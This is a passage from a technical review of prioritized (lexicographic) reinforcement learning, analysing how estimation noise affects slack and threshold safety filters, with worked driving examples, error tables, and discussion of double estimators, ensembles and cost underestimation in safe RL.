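Widening the gap between the best action and the others also makes flips less likely. Schaul and colleagues tried advantage learning, which artificially lowers the values of inferior actions, and churn fell substantially. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) reports wider gaps in an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. For a prioritized agent, however, artificially wide gaps on the top objective could push acceptable actions below a threshold or outside the slack.

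Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the choice of action more gradual by giving each action a probability proportional to exp(Q̂/T), where a higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. They prove that if T is at least 1/κ times the largest difference between two runs' estimates, the runs' policies differ by at most 2κ in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. A single run cannot access another run's estimates, so the agent uses the disagreement between two networks trained side by side. On 18 control tasks, the method reduced the difference between runs by two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by about half. The researchers measured consistency between training runs, not between successive updates. The formula also gives every action some probability,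 so a safety filter would still have to remove forbidden actions.

An agent can also wait before changing its policy. The method in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) keeps the policy it is evaluating fixed until the value estimates have nearly stopped changing, while a separate policy collects data. In a small maze of four rooms, it kept the initial policy until round 30. Around iteration 80, the standard method PPO, which updates its policy immediately, lost much of what it had learned.

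The studies by Schaul and colleagues, by Gordon, and by Young and Sutton all used a single objective, as did the work on these remedies, so they do not show how often the admissible set of a prioritized agent changes, or whether reducing churn would steady it. Of the remedies, waiting seems the easiest to adapt. The agent could keep its admissible sets fixed while it learns the speed values, and update them only when the safety estimates have settled. This would prevent the speed targets from jumping at every update, but any mistake in a fixed set would remain until the next revision. A less drastic way to steady the sets would be a rule with memory, which changes an action's status only after a clear change in its estimate.

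## How wide should the tolerance band be?

Small errors and flips matter less if the filter ignores small differences between actions. The tolerance δ in the slack filter is how much of the top objective the designer is willing to give up, but it also has to allow for errors in the estimates.

Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed threshold with slack in their deep networks because of those errors. A deep Q-network may never converge to the true values, so a threshold of −0.15 may not correspond to a 15% risk of collision. Slack cancels any error common to all the actions, but not errors that differ between them, so the band must be wide enough to allow for these.

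### A band that allows for errors

Suppose that no estimate in a state is wrong by more than ε, and that the designer wants to keep every action whose true value is within δ of the best. An acceptable action may look worse than it is by ε, while the best action looks better by ε:

Q̂(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a) − ε ≥ max Q(s, a′) − δ − ε ≥ max Q̂(s, a′) − δ − 2ε

A filter with a slack of δ + 2ε therefore never drops an acceptable action. The errors can also favour a bad action. If an action passes this wider filter, then

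Q(s, a) ≥ Q̂(s, a) − ε ≥ max Q̂(s, a′) − δ − 3ε ≥ max Q(s, a′) − δ − 4ε

so the worst action it can admit is δ + 4ε below the best. A designer who cares more about keeping bad actions out can narrow the slack to δ − 2ε, provided this is positive. The filter then admits nothing worse than δ, but it is certain to keep only the actions within δ − 4ε of the best.

The allowance of 2ε covers the worst case, in which one action's estimate is too high by ε and another's is too low by ε. If most of the error is shared by all actions, a smaller allowance is enough.

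In the driving example, the slow merge is 0.05 less safe than braking and the fast merge is 0.14 less safe. With δ = 0.08 and errors of up to 0.01, the wider slack is 0.10 and admits actions at most 0.12 below the best, so the filter keeps the slow merge and rejects the fast one. With errors of up to 0.02, the slack is 0.12 and the limit is 0.16, so the fast merge might pass. The original slack of 0.08 would still always reject the fast merge, but it might also reject the slow one.

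Gaussian errors have no maximum, so the designer has to choose the probability of keeping an acceptable action. Gupta's screening rule for simulated designs then gives the allowance for noise. With four actions and independent errors, adding about 2.9σ to δ keeps any given acceptable action at least 95% of the time. For σ = 0.02, the slack is 0.138. The table gives approximate error rates at that noise level.

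| Slack | Slow merge wrongly dropped | Fast merge wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 19% | 0.5% |
| 0.095 | 7% | 2% |
| 0.12 | 1% | 15% |
| 0.138 | 0.1% | 37% |

The widest band almost never excludes the slow merge, but it admits the fast merge more than a third of the time. A slack of 0.095 gives the fewest errors overall because it is halfway between 0.05 and 0.14. However, the designer would have to know the true values to set it there.

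### Why the rule does not carry over to the second objective

The safety filter searches for the best action among all those available, a set the agent knows exactly. The speed filter searches only the actions that the safety filter kept, and that set may be wrong. Suppose the car has comfort as a third objective, a slack of 1 on speed, and speed estimates with no error.

| Result of the safety filter | Best speed | Speed cutoff | Actions left for comfort |
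|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 | hold speed, merge slowly |
| Fast merge wrongly admitted | 4 | 3 | merge slowly, merge fast |
| Slow merge wrongly dropped | 2 | 1 | brake, hold speed |

When the safety filter admits the fast merge, the speed filter drops holding speed, an acceptable action. When the safety filter drops the slow merge, the speed filter admits braking, although braking is 2 units slower than the best permitted action. The rule adds nothing to the slack on speed because the speed estimates are exact. The extra slack needed here depends on how much the speed values of the misjudged actions differ from those of the other actions, and that difference can be any size. Widening the safety band to keep the slow merge also makes the error in the second row more common.

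Mistakes in the safety filter also distort the speed estimates by changing the learning targets of earlier states. The rule applies to speed without change only if the filter is right in every state, which is guaranteed if no action's true safety value lies within 2ε of the true cutoff.

### What a wide band can cost

A loss that is acceptable in one decision can add up over many. The worst-case limit of δ/(1 − γ) is the sum of a loss of δ at every step:

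δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and colleagues prove that a learning agent stays within this limit once its estimates have converged. But the limit can be very loose. Li and Czarnecki trained their agents with a slack of 0.2, which gives a limit of 20 at γ = 0.99. If a collision carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, no policy can lose more than 1, so every policy meets a limit of 20.

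No proof can lower this limit for all tasks, because Skalse and colleagues describe a task that reaches it. The task has a single state, where one action earns δ at every step and the other earns nothing. The two Q-values differ by exactly δ, because the agent could return to the better action after one step. An agent with a slack of δ may therefore choose the worthless action forever. In most tasks, the agent has fewer opportunities to give up value. If the car gives up 0.08 at every twentieth step, the loss at γ = 0.99 is 0.08/(1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 0.44, compared with 8 if it does so at every step.

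The limit also covers the second objective, but not the third. A wider band on the first objective leaves more actions available for the second, so the best achievable value on the second does not fall. But an added action may score so well on the second objective that the filter removes the others, and its value on the third could be anything.

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* uses the same calculation in reverse. The designer decides how much the objective may lose in total, and the planner multiplies this by 1 − γ to get the slack for each decision. For a total loss of 0.08 at γ = 0.99, the slack is 0.0008. This works for a planner that computes its values exactly, but for a learner with σ = 0.02 the noise is 25 times as large as the slack, so the filter would keep both of two equally safe actions only about 2% of the time.

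Widening the band to accommodate noisy estimates therefore weakens the guarantee. A slack of δ + 2ε raises the limit to (δ + 4ε)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an ε of only 0.0025 makes this limit at least 1, however small δ is, so it is useless for collisions.

### A slack below the smallest gap

For convergence to a policy that follows the strict priority order, Skalse and colleagues require a slack that is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, in any state and for any objective:

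0 < δ < min | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a′) |, with the minimum over all i, s and a ≠ a′

Let g be this smallest difference. If no error exceeds ε, the filter keeps two tied best actions as long as 2ε ≤ δ, and excludes an inferior action as long as 2ε < g − δ. Setting the slack δ to g/2 tolerates the widest range of errors, any below g/4. If the learning rate decays in the standard way, the errors eventually become this small, and from then on the filter keeps exactly the best actions.

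In the driving example, the smallest difference in safety is 0.01, between braking and holding speed. To meet the condition, the slack would have to be below 0.01, and even at the best slack setting the errors would have to be below 0.0025. The car would then always brake, because meeting the condition reproduces the strict ordering. A designer who wants the car to merge slowly therefore has to violate the condition.

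The designer also cannot check the condition in advance, because g depends on values the agent has not yet learned. A task with 10,000 states and four actions has 60,000 pairs of actions for each objective, and a single close pair makes g small. In a continuous state space, there may be no smallest difference. If one manoeuvre is safer than another in light traffic and riskier in heavy traffic, the two are equally safe at some traffic level in between, and the difference between their values shrinks towards zero as traffic approaches that level.

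Taken literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, because a tie makes g zero and then no positive slack satisfies the condition. But under a strict ordering, the second objective only matters when actions tie on the first, so g is more sensibly read as the smallest difference between unequal values. The proof still works, since it only requires the filter to keep all the tied best actions, and no others, once the estimates are accurate enough.

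### Letting the slack vary

The slack can be a single constant, or it can depend on the state, the objective, the time step and the current estimates. Skalse and colleagues prove their results for this more general version.

A slack that shrinks over time can start wide, while the estimates are poor, and become strict later, but it may shrink faster than the errors do. Suppose two merges are equally safe, and the agent estimates each by averaging returns with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 900 tries of each, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.014. If the slack after n tries is 1/n, it has fallen to 0.0011 by then, and the filter keeps both merges only about 6% of the time. After 10,000 tries, it keeps both only 2% of the time. A slack of 1/n^¼ shrinks slowly enough, since it is still 0.10 after 10,000 tries, when the standard deviation of the difference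 is 0.004. But it admits the fast merge for about the first 2,600 tries.

A designer who wants a permanent tolerance could let the slack shrink towards δ instead of zero. Skalse and colleagues suggest linking the rate of shrinking to how quickly the estimates are changing. They conjecture that this would guarantee convergence with high probability, but they did not develop the idea. They also note that the policy might oscillate forever if an action lies exactly on the edge of the final band. They consider this unlikely, but with a constant learning rate, noise can cause the same oscillation when an action is merely close to the edge.

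If the designer does not know the scale of the rewards, the slack can be set in proportion to the absolute value of the best estimate. Errors in that estimate then change the slack too. For example, a slack of 0.08 is 1.6 times the absolute value of the best safety value, −0.05. If the agent overestimates braking by 0.04, the best estimate becomes −0.01 and the proportional slack shrinks to 0.016. The cutoff rises to −0.026, and only braking passes the filter. A constant slack of 0.08 would still have excluded the slow merge, but it would have left holding speed as an option.

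They also suggest rounding the estimates so that nearby values become equal. Rounding sorts values into fixed bins regardless of their distance from the best one. If the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1, −0.149 shares a bin with −0.051 but not with −0.151. Noise can still move an estimate back and forth between two bins if it lies near their boundary.

The slack can also depend on the situation. In a model by Wray and colleagues, the order of priorities changes with the state, and each objective has its own slack. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner puts those roads first and allows no slack. If the driver is alert, travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack so that the route can include more of those roads. A learning agent would need some slack even when the driver is tired, because its value estimates are noisy.

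### When no single slack works

Tercan and Prabhu's mazes show why the slack may have to differ between states. The top objective is to reach a goal with reward R, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Because of discounting, each extra step to the goal multiplies the value by γ.

In the smallest maze, the agent should make a detour around the bad tiles near the start. The detour takes two extra steps and lowers the value from γR to γ³R, so the slack must satisfy

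δ ≥ γR − γ³R = Rγ(1 − γ²)

Later, the agent stands in a corner next to the goal. If it walks into the wall, it stays where it is and loses one step, which lowers the value from R to γR. This does no harm on the second objective, so the filter has to exclude it:

δ < R − γR = R(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the slack must be at least 0.0197R to allow the detour, but a slack of 0.01R or more also lets the agent walk into the wall forever. A slack can allow the detour and prevent this only if γ is below about 0.62, far lower than the values designers normally use.

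A longer maze has several rows of bad tiles, some worse than others. Every detour takes two extra steps, and the designer wants the agent to avoid only the worst rows, which lie near the start and near the goal. A constant slack cannot achieve this. Because of discounting, a detour lowers the value more the closer it is to the goal, so a slack that permits the last detour also permits all the earlier ones. A slack proportional to the best value fails too, because every detour lowers the value by the same fraction, 1 − γ².

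Tercan and Prabhu tried to stop the needless wandering by giving the second objective a tolerance too. The agent then picked the action that was best for the first objective from those that passed both filters. An agent in the corner would head for the goal, because walking into the wall gains nothing on the second objective. But the two tolerances interacted in complicated ways, and success depended heavily on both. The method also failed to solve the longer maze.

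### Results from simulated driving

The best-known results for a slack filter with deep networks come from Li and Czarnecki's driving agents. They trained three agents at a simulated junction of a major and a minor road and tested each on 1,000 random episodes. One agent learned from a weighted sum of the rewards. The other two used slack filters, with a slack of 0.2 on safety during training. One of these two learned factored safety values, one for each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles, and used the lowest as the safety value of an action.

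| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Slack filter | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Slack filter with factored values | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

With 1,000 episodes, the collision rates have standard errors of about 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, so the differences are not due to chance in the test episodes. But the agents differed in much more than the slack. The filtering agents had separate networks for safety and traffic rules, and could explore one objective at a time. Hand-written rules removed invalid lane changes and handled comfort and speed. The weighted agent had to learn everything with one network, and it had not found an acceptable policy after 30 hours of training. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights with little improvement, but acknowledge that good ones might exist.

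The two filtering agents used the same kind of filter, so the fall from 10.9% to 3.6% probably came mainly from the factored values. These values may have been more accurate, since learning about each vehicle separately cut training to about a sixth as many steps. Taking the lowest of 32 values also makes an agent more cautious, and the comparison does not separate this effect from any gain in accuracy.

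Li and Czarnecki also tuned the safety slack by hand on the training scenarios before the test, so their results don't measure how much worse the method would do with a poorly chosen slack. The tuning does not seem to have been specific to the junction, because the agent with factored values had a collision rate of 3.5% on a ring road that was not in its training scenarios. To isolate the effect of slack, they would have needed to train otherwise identical agents with a fixed threshold, with no slack, and with several different slacks.

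Skalse and colleagues' experiments with a deep Q-network leave the same question open. In a task where a cart had to stay inside a safe region, their agent earned the most reward of the safer methods. In a large grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest of all the methods but earned no reward. A band too narrow for the network's errors could have caused this by filtering out safe routes to the goal, but other learning problems could have too. The researchers did not report results for different tolerances.

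### Choosing the number by hand

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extended the slack filter to robots with continuous actions, such as the joint movements of an arm. The agent first learns only the most important subtask, then learns the next one using only actions whose estimated values for the first are close enough to the best. In a navigation task, it kept avoiding an obstacle completely while it learned to reach a goal, whereas all five comparison methods got worse at avoiding it.

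They list the choice of tolerances as a limitation of the method. A tolerance has to be on the same scale as the learned Q-values, and that scale is hard to judge when a network produces them. Their Q-values also include a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, so a difference of 0.2 does not translate directly into a difference in risk.

Rietz and colleagues recommend inspecting the learned values in a few important states and choosing a tolerance that excludes the undesirable actions. If there are too many actions to list, the designer can sample them and look at the minimum, maximum and percentiles of their values. This is easier once the top subtask has finished training, because early estimates differ less and a tolerance fitted to them would later be too narrow.

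At the junction, a designer with accurate values would see that the slack must lie between 0.05 and 0.14, and could choose the midpoint, 0.095. With several important states, a single slack must be larger than the greatest sacrifice the designer wants to permit in any of them and smaller than the least one they want to forbid. No such number exists in Tercan and Prabhu's mazes, so the designer would need different slacks for different states, or a different filter.

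Recent work still leaves the width to judgement. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* requires an expert to set the tolerance. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) present a planning method that uses the same small slack for every objective, but they do not report its value. Their objectives include the worst cost of any single step and the total cost of a route, and a slack that is negligible for one can be substantial for the other. Their planner uses a known model of the environment, so the slack does not have to allow for sampling noise.

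None of these studies measured the errors in the estimates and then varied the slack to match, so the δ + 2ε rule remains untested as a way to choose the slack. A small task with known values would be enough for a first test. Researchers could set the noise level through the learning rate, train agents with a range of slacks, and count how often each filter drops a good action or admits a bad one.

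## Do double estimators and ensembles make the filter reliable?

A wider band tolerates errors in the estimates, while training several estimators for the same objective can make those errors smaller. A pair of estimators can remove most of the upward bias from the learning target, and averaging a larger number reduces noise. Neither step makes the filter reliable on its own, because the slack filter makes mistakes even with unbiased estimates, and estimators that learn from the same experience tend to share errors.

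### One estimate selects, the other evaluates

The upward bias arises because ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to find the best next action and to value it. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning separates the two jobs. The agent keeps two tables of estimates, X and Y, and learns from each step as follows:

1. It takes action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It picks one of the two tables at random to update, say X.
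3. It finds the action a* that has the highest estimate in X for state s′.
4. It looks up the value of a* in Y and updates X:

X(s, a) ← X(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Y(s′, a*) − X(s, a) ]

When the agent picks Y instead, the tables swap roles. Each step of experience updates only one table, so the two have largely independent errors. (They are not fully independent, because each table learns from values in the other.)

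In the earlier example of two actions both worth 0, the maximum of the noisy estimates averaged 0.05. With two tables, the action selected using X still tends to be overestimated in X, but its estimate in Y is as likely to be too low as too high. The target therefore averages 0, the correct value.

If the actions are not equally good, the double estimate is too low on average, because X sometimes selects an inferior action and Y then values it correctly:

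E[ Y(s′, a*) ] = sum over a′ of P(X selects a′) · Q(s′, a′) ≤ max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the next state offers only braking, with a true value of −0.05, and a slow merge, with a true value of −0.10, and the estimates have independent Gaussian errors with σ = 0.05. X ranks the slow merge first 24% of the time, so the double estimate averages −0.05 − 0.24 × 0.05 = −0.062, while the ordinary maximum averages −0.040. The true maximum is −0.05, so here double Q-learning replaces an overestimate of 0.010 with an underestimate of 0.012. An underestimate is usually less dangerous for a safety reward.

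### The lexicographic version

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adapts the method to several objectives. The agent keeps two tables, Xᵢ and Yᵢ, for each objective i, and selects a* only from the actions that the more important objectives allow:

a* = the action in Aᵢ₋₁(s′) with the highest Xᵢ(s′, a′)

Xᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Xᵢ(s, a) + α · [ rᵢ + γᵢ · Yᵢ(s′, a*) ]

To choose its own actions, the agent applies the slack filter to the average of the two tables, ½(Xᵢ + Yᵢ).

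Skalse and colleagues prove that this version converges to a policy that follows the strict priority order. Their proof handles one objective at a time, as does the proof for the ordinary update. After some time the admissible sets are correct and stay correct, and the agent then learns the next objective as an ordinary double Q-learner would. What it learned earlier from incorrect sets affects only the starting values for this learning, and that effect fades.

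The proof shows that such a time exists but not when it comes, so an agent that stops training after a million steps is not guaranteed to have reached it. The researchers state that their algorithms do not ensure safety during learning. The theorem also requires the conditions discussed earlier, including a decaying learning rate and a slack below the smallest gap between action values. The ordinary lexicographic update converges under the same conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the double one. For larger slacks, the researchers' bound of δ/(1 − γ) on the loss applies to the ordinary update but not the double one.

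Their experiments do not show whether the double estimator makes the filter reliable either. They ran the double version on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, to see how learning time grows with the number of objectives. They used a constant learning rate of 0.01, which the theorem does not allow, and measured when the average reward settled, not how often the filter was wrong. In their safety tasks, the deep network used the ordinary update. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's controller with threshold filters always used a double estimator, so there is no single-estimator version to compare it with. The other experiments in this section had no priority filter, so applying their results to one is an inference.

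### The filter still takes a maximum

Double Q-learning corrects the maximum in the learning target. The slack filter takes another maximum when it sets the cutoff, and this one remains.

The earlier error rates for the driving example already assumed unbiased estimates. At σ = 0.05, the highest of the four safety estimates averages about −0.02, so the cutoff averages about −0.10 instead of −0.13. That average cutoff is almost exactly the true value of the slow merge, which the filter wrongly dropped 46% of the time. A perfect double estimator with the same noise would not change that error rate.

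A threshold filter benefits more, because its cutoff is fixed, so none of the bias in an estimate cancels out. In the earlier example, the maximum in the learning target raised the average estimate for the fast merge to −0.136. At σ = 0.05, the fast merge then passes the threshold of −0.15 about 61% of the time. Without the bias, noise alone makes it pass 21% of the time.

A designer could also use the two Q-tables separately in the slack filter, with X selecting the reference action and Y supplying all the values compared. This removes the upward bias from the cutoff but loses the benefit of averaging. The table compares the two approaches when braking is the only alternative and each Q-table has independent errors of σ = 0.05.

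| Slack filter with δ = 0.08 | Slow merge wrongly dropped | Fast merge wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| X selects, Y compares | 25% | 22% |
| Average of X and Y | 27% | 12% |

Averaging is clearly better here. It drops the slow merge slightly more often but admits the fast merge only about half as often.

### Averaging reduces only the errors that differ

Let K estimators for the same action each have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, all divided by K²:

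variance of the average = σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ]

If the errors are independent, the variance is σ²/K, so it is limited only by how many estimators the designer can run. Correlation between the errors keeps it from falling below ρσ². The next table applies the formula to the slow merge with σ = 0.05, assuming that errors for different actions are independent. The slack column compares the slow merge with braking alone.

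| Estimators | Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average | Threshold −0.15 drops the slow merge | Slack 0.08 drops the slow merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.050 | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.035 | 8% | 27% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.025 | 2% | 20% |
| 16 | 0 | 0.013 | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 10% | 30% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.036 | 9% | 28% |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 0.035 | 8% | 27% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of estimators reduces noise no more than two independent ones would. Less noise also means less bias in the slack cutoff. With four independent estimators, the cutoff would average about −0.12, only 0.01 above its correct position.

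Networks trained on the same experience are likely to have strongly correlated errors. If a slow merge has a 10% risk of collision, there is a 35% chance that the car's first ten slow merges are all safe. If they are, every network trained on them will tend to underestimate the risk, whatever its initial weights. Averaging the networks can cancel differences that come from initialization and the order of updates, but it can't remove the shared underestimate.

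Giving each estimator its own share of the experience makes their errors more independent, but each then has less to learn from. In a table with a constant learning rate, this has much the same effect as lowering that rate. At α = 0.1, the estimate for the slow merge had a standard deviation of 0.069. Averaging two such tables, each updated after half of the merges, reduces it to 0.049. A single table with α = 0.05 reduces it to 0.048 and learns about as slowly as the pair.

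### Averages, minimums and random subsets

Several well-known methods combine estimators in the learning target. One of them, Averaged-DQN, averages the values from several past copies of one network. Chen and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that this makes the target less variable. Smaller errors also reduce the upward bias when the agent takes the maximum. The copies come from the same training run, so their errors are probably correlated.

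Maxmin Q-learning trains several estimators, values each action at its lowest estimate, and then takes the maximum over actions. Taking the minimum lowers the values and taking the maximum raises them, so the number of estimators controls the bias. Extending Thrun and Schwartz's calculation to this case, with four equally good actions and independent errors uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, gives the following average error in the resulting value.

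| Estimators in the minimum | Average error of the highest value |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.060 |
| 2 | +0.019 |
| 3 | −0.007 |
| 4 | −0.024 |

Three estimators almost cancel the bias here, but the best number of estimators depends on how many actions there are, how close their values are and how strongly the errors are correlated. When one action is clearly best, there is little upward bias to cancel, so taking the minimum of their estimates makes the value too low.

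TD3, a method for controlling robots with continuous actions, takes the lower of two estimates, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. REDQ trains a larger ensemble and takes the minimum over a small random subset at each update. The size of the subset controls the bias, and the larger ensemble helps keep training stable when the agent makes many updates per step of experience.

A minimum reduces variance less than an average does. For two independent Gaussian estimates, the variance of the minimum is 68% of σ², compared with 50% for the average. The minimum also lies 0.028 below the true value on average when σ = 0.05. If the designer applied the threshold filter of −0.15 directly to these combinations, its error rates would be:

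| Estimate used by the filter | Slow merge wrongly dropped | Fast merge wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 16% | 21% |
| Average of two | 8% | 13% |
| Minimum of two | 29% | 4% |

Averaging the estimates reduces both kinds of mistake. Taking the minimum reduces one kind but increases the other, which suits a designer who cares far more about avoiding collisions than about speed. In a slack filter, lowering all action values equally doesn't change which actions pass, so the minimum would have little advantage over the average.

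### Training two networks on Atari games

In Double DQN, the standard deep version of double Q-learning, the second estimator is an older copy of the first, so their errors remain correlated. Nagarajan and colleagues built Deep Double Q-learning, which is closer to the original algorithm and trains two value functions on different batches of stored experience. Each function has its own learning target, for which it selects the next action and the other function evaluates it. The agent acts on the average of the two functions, as in the lexicographic version.

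Researchers compared Deep Double Q-learning with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. They measured overestimation as the difference between predicted values and the returns the agents then collected. Double DQN overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. Deep Double Q-learning reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47. After scores were scaled to human performance, the average of the middle half of its results was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

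The main version of the method uses one network with two sets of outputs. One variant shares only the early, image-processing layers, and another uses two separate networks. The less the two value functions shared, the lower their estimates were. With separate networks, the estimates were often too low, which the theory of double Q-learning allows. Scores did not follow the same order. The typical score was 32% above Double DQN's with partial sharing and 23% above it with separate networks.

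They then gave each function its own store of experience in 11 of the games. This lowered the estimates further, but scores fell substantially when the functions used separate networks. Making two estimators more independent therefore reduces bias but worsens learning, at least when each has less data to learn from.

These results support using two trained functions rather than one network and its older copy, but they do not show how much a slack filter would gain. This is because the researchers averaged the error over all the state-action pairs the agent visited, while a slack filter depends on the difference between two errors in the same state. The case for using the method with a threshold filter is stronger.

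### Larger ensembles on limited data

A study by Chen and colleagues from August 2026 is more relevant to the filter's problem. They identify noise in the choice of action as a separate cause of instability, besides the loop of rising values described earlier. Even when errors average zero, a greedy agent picks the wrong action if the errors favor it by more than the true gap between the two actions' values. The agent then collects less useful experience, which slows later learning.

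The method uses an ensemble of networks. In the learning target, each network evaluates an action that another network selected, which reduces the upward bias. When the agent acts, it averages all the networks' estimates, which reduces noise. Each network predicts a set of quantiles of the future return instead of a single number, and the agent averages these too. Three further measures prevent values from growing too large and reset layers in which a few weights dominate.

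They tested it on Atari-100K, where the agent has only 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 games. The method's average over the middle half of scores was 1.070, where 1 is human performance, compared with 1.045 for BBF, the best earlier method. It beat human scores in 14 games and BBF's in 12, but BBF had the higher plain average, 2.247 against 1.799. On Procgen, where the agent trains on 200 generated levels and then plays unseen ones, it scored 0.39 and the standard method PPO scored 0.27.

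The researchers also varied the size of the ensemble from 2 to 16 networks in four games. Larger ensembles generally learned faster and scored higher, although the pattern was less regular in *Breakout*. We would expect this if averaging makes the choice of action more reliable. But changing the number of networks also changes the learning targets, and the researchers reported scores, not how often the preferred action changed. The results therefore support using large ensembles but don't show how much of the gain comes from less noise.

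One of their measures would need careful use in a prioritized agent. After a step with a positive reward, it bars the learning target from using the same action again in the next state. Of the four games tested, it clearly helped only in *Alien*. In the driving example it would affect only the speed values, because after a reward for holding speed, the target could not assume that the car would hold its speed again, even if that were the best permitted action.

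### Underestimated costs in safe reinforcement learning

The best evidence on what biased safety estimates do in practice comes from constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. A common approach gives the cost a weight λ and trains the policy to maximize

Q̂(reward) − λ · [ Q̂(cost) − d ]

The weight λ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The method has no priority filter, and λ trades reward against cost, which a strict order would not allow. But the method compares an estimate with a fixed number, as a threshold filter does. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank actions correctly, but that a slight error in the cost estimate can push λ in the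 wrong direction. The same distinction separates the two filters.

The policy seeks actions with low estimated costs, so it tends to choose actions whose costs are underestimated. Wu and colleagues measured this in SAC-Lag, a method of this type that learns from stored experience. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes and found that the estimated costs were much lower than the average actual costs. The agent often exceeded the limit.

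Their remedy trains several cost networks, averages their estimates, and adds k times the spread between them. With k set to zero, which leaves only the average, there were significantly more violations, and in two navigation tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, the agent never learned to stay within the limit. The networks all learned from the same data and differed only in their initial weights, so they probably shared much of their error. Adding more networks generally lowered the cost, but overall performance was not very sensitive to their number.

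Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in two other methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, using averages over 1,000 episodes as the true costs. They correct it by storing recently visited unsafe states and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them. This extra cost shrinks when the estimates become too high. The correction brought the bias close to zero and was more accurate than a cost estimate based on TD3's pair of estimators.

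They also replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. Adding the same amount to every estimate is therefore not a dependable safety margin. In a threshold filter, it would have the same effect as a stricter threshold. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) takes a more selective approach for agents that learn only from recorded data. It trains the cost estimates of unsafe or unfamiliar actions to stay above a set level.

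Rare costs make the problem harder. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) pool the predicted quantiles of several cost networks, and in some tasks discard the lowest ones to counter underestimation. In navigation tasks with few hazards, the networks underestimated costs early in training and the agent exceeded its limit, but the bias approached zero as training continued. They conclude that underestimation, not the way the agent explores, is "the major bottleneck" when costs are sparse.

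They also trained agents to drive in a simulator and tested each for 2,000 episodes per scenario.

| Collisions in 2,000 episodes | Wu and colleagues' method | Pooled quantiles, earlier exploration rule | Pooled quantiles, new exploration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 36 | 28 | 21 |

Both methods with pooled quantiles had fewer collisions than Wu and colleagues' method, which suggests that the better cost estimates helped. But the methods also explored differently, and the researchers trained each one only once. With the earlier exploration rule, the car ran out of time in 887 of the overtaking episodes, and a car that does not overtake has fewer chances to collide.

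Pooling may make the cost networks' errors highly correlated, because all the networks learn from the same combined target. Li and colleagues warn that the networks' estimates may then be too similar in situations unlike any in their training, where they are least reliable.

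## Should the filter use confidence bounds instead of single estimates?

A single estimate doesn't show how much data it is based on, so the filter treats an average of −0.10 over ten merges the same as an average of −0.10 over 10,000. A confidence interval adds this information by giving a lower bound L and an upper bound U, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that the true value lies between them.

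### Acceptable, unacceptable and undecided actions

Under a threshold τ, an interval sorts each action into one of three groups:

- acceptable, if L ≥ τ
- unacceptable, if U < τ
- undecided, if τ lies between the two bounds

If the errors are Gaussian, a 95% interval extends 1.96σ on each side of the estimate. The table shows the intervals for the driving example when every estimate equals its true value. No interval extends above 0, the highest possible safety value.

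| Action | Interval at σ = 0.02 | Result for τ = −0.15 | Interval at σ = 0.05 | Result for τ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.089 to −0.011 | acceptable | −0.148 to 0 | acceptable |
| Hold speed | −0.099 to −0.021 | acceptable | −0.158 to 0 | undecided |
| Merge slowly | −0.139 to −0.061 | acceptable | −0.198 to −0.002 | undecided |
| Merge fast | −0.229 to −0.151 | unacceptable | −0.288 to −0.092 | undecided |

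With the smaller error, the intervals sort all four actions correctly. With the larger one, three actions are undecided, and the car's behavior depends on whether the filter admits them. A filter that admits them compares U with the threshold, and the car merges fast. If the filter compares L instead, it excludes them, and the car can only brake. The error rates below, for σ = 0.05, allow for random variation in the estimates.

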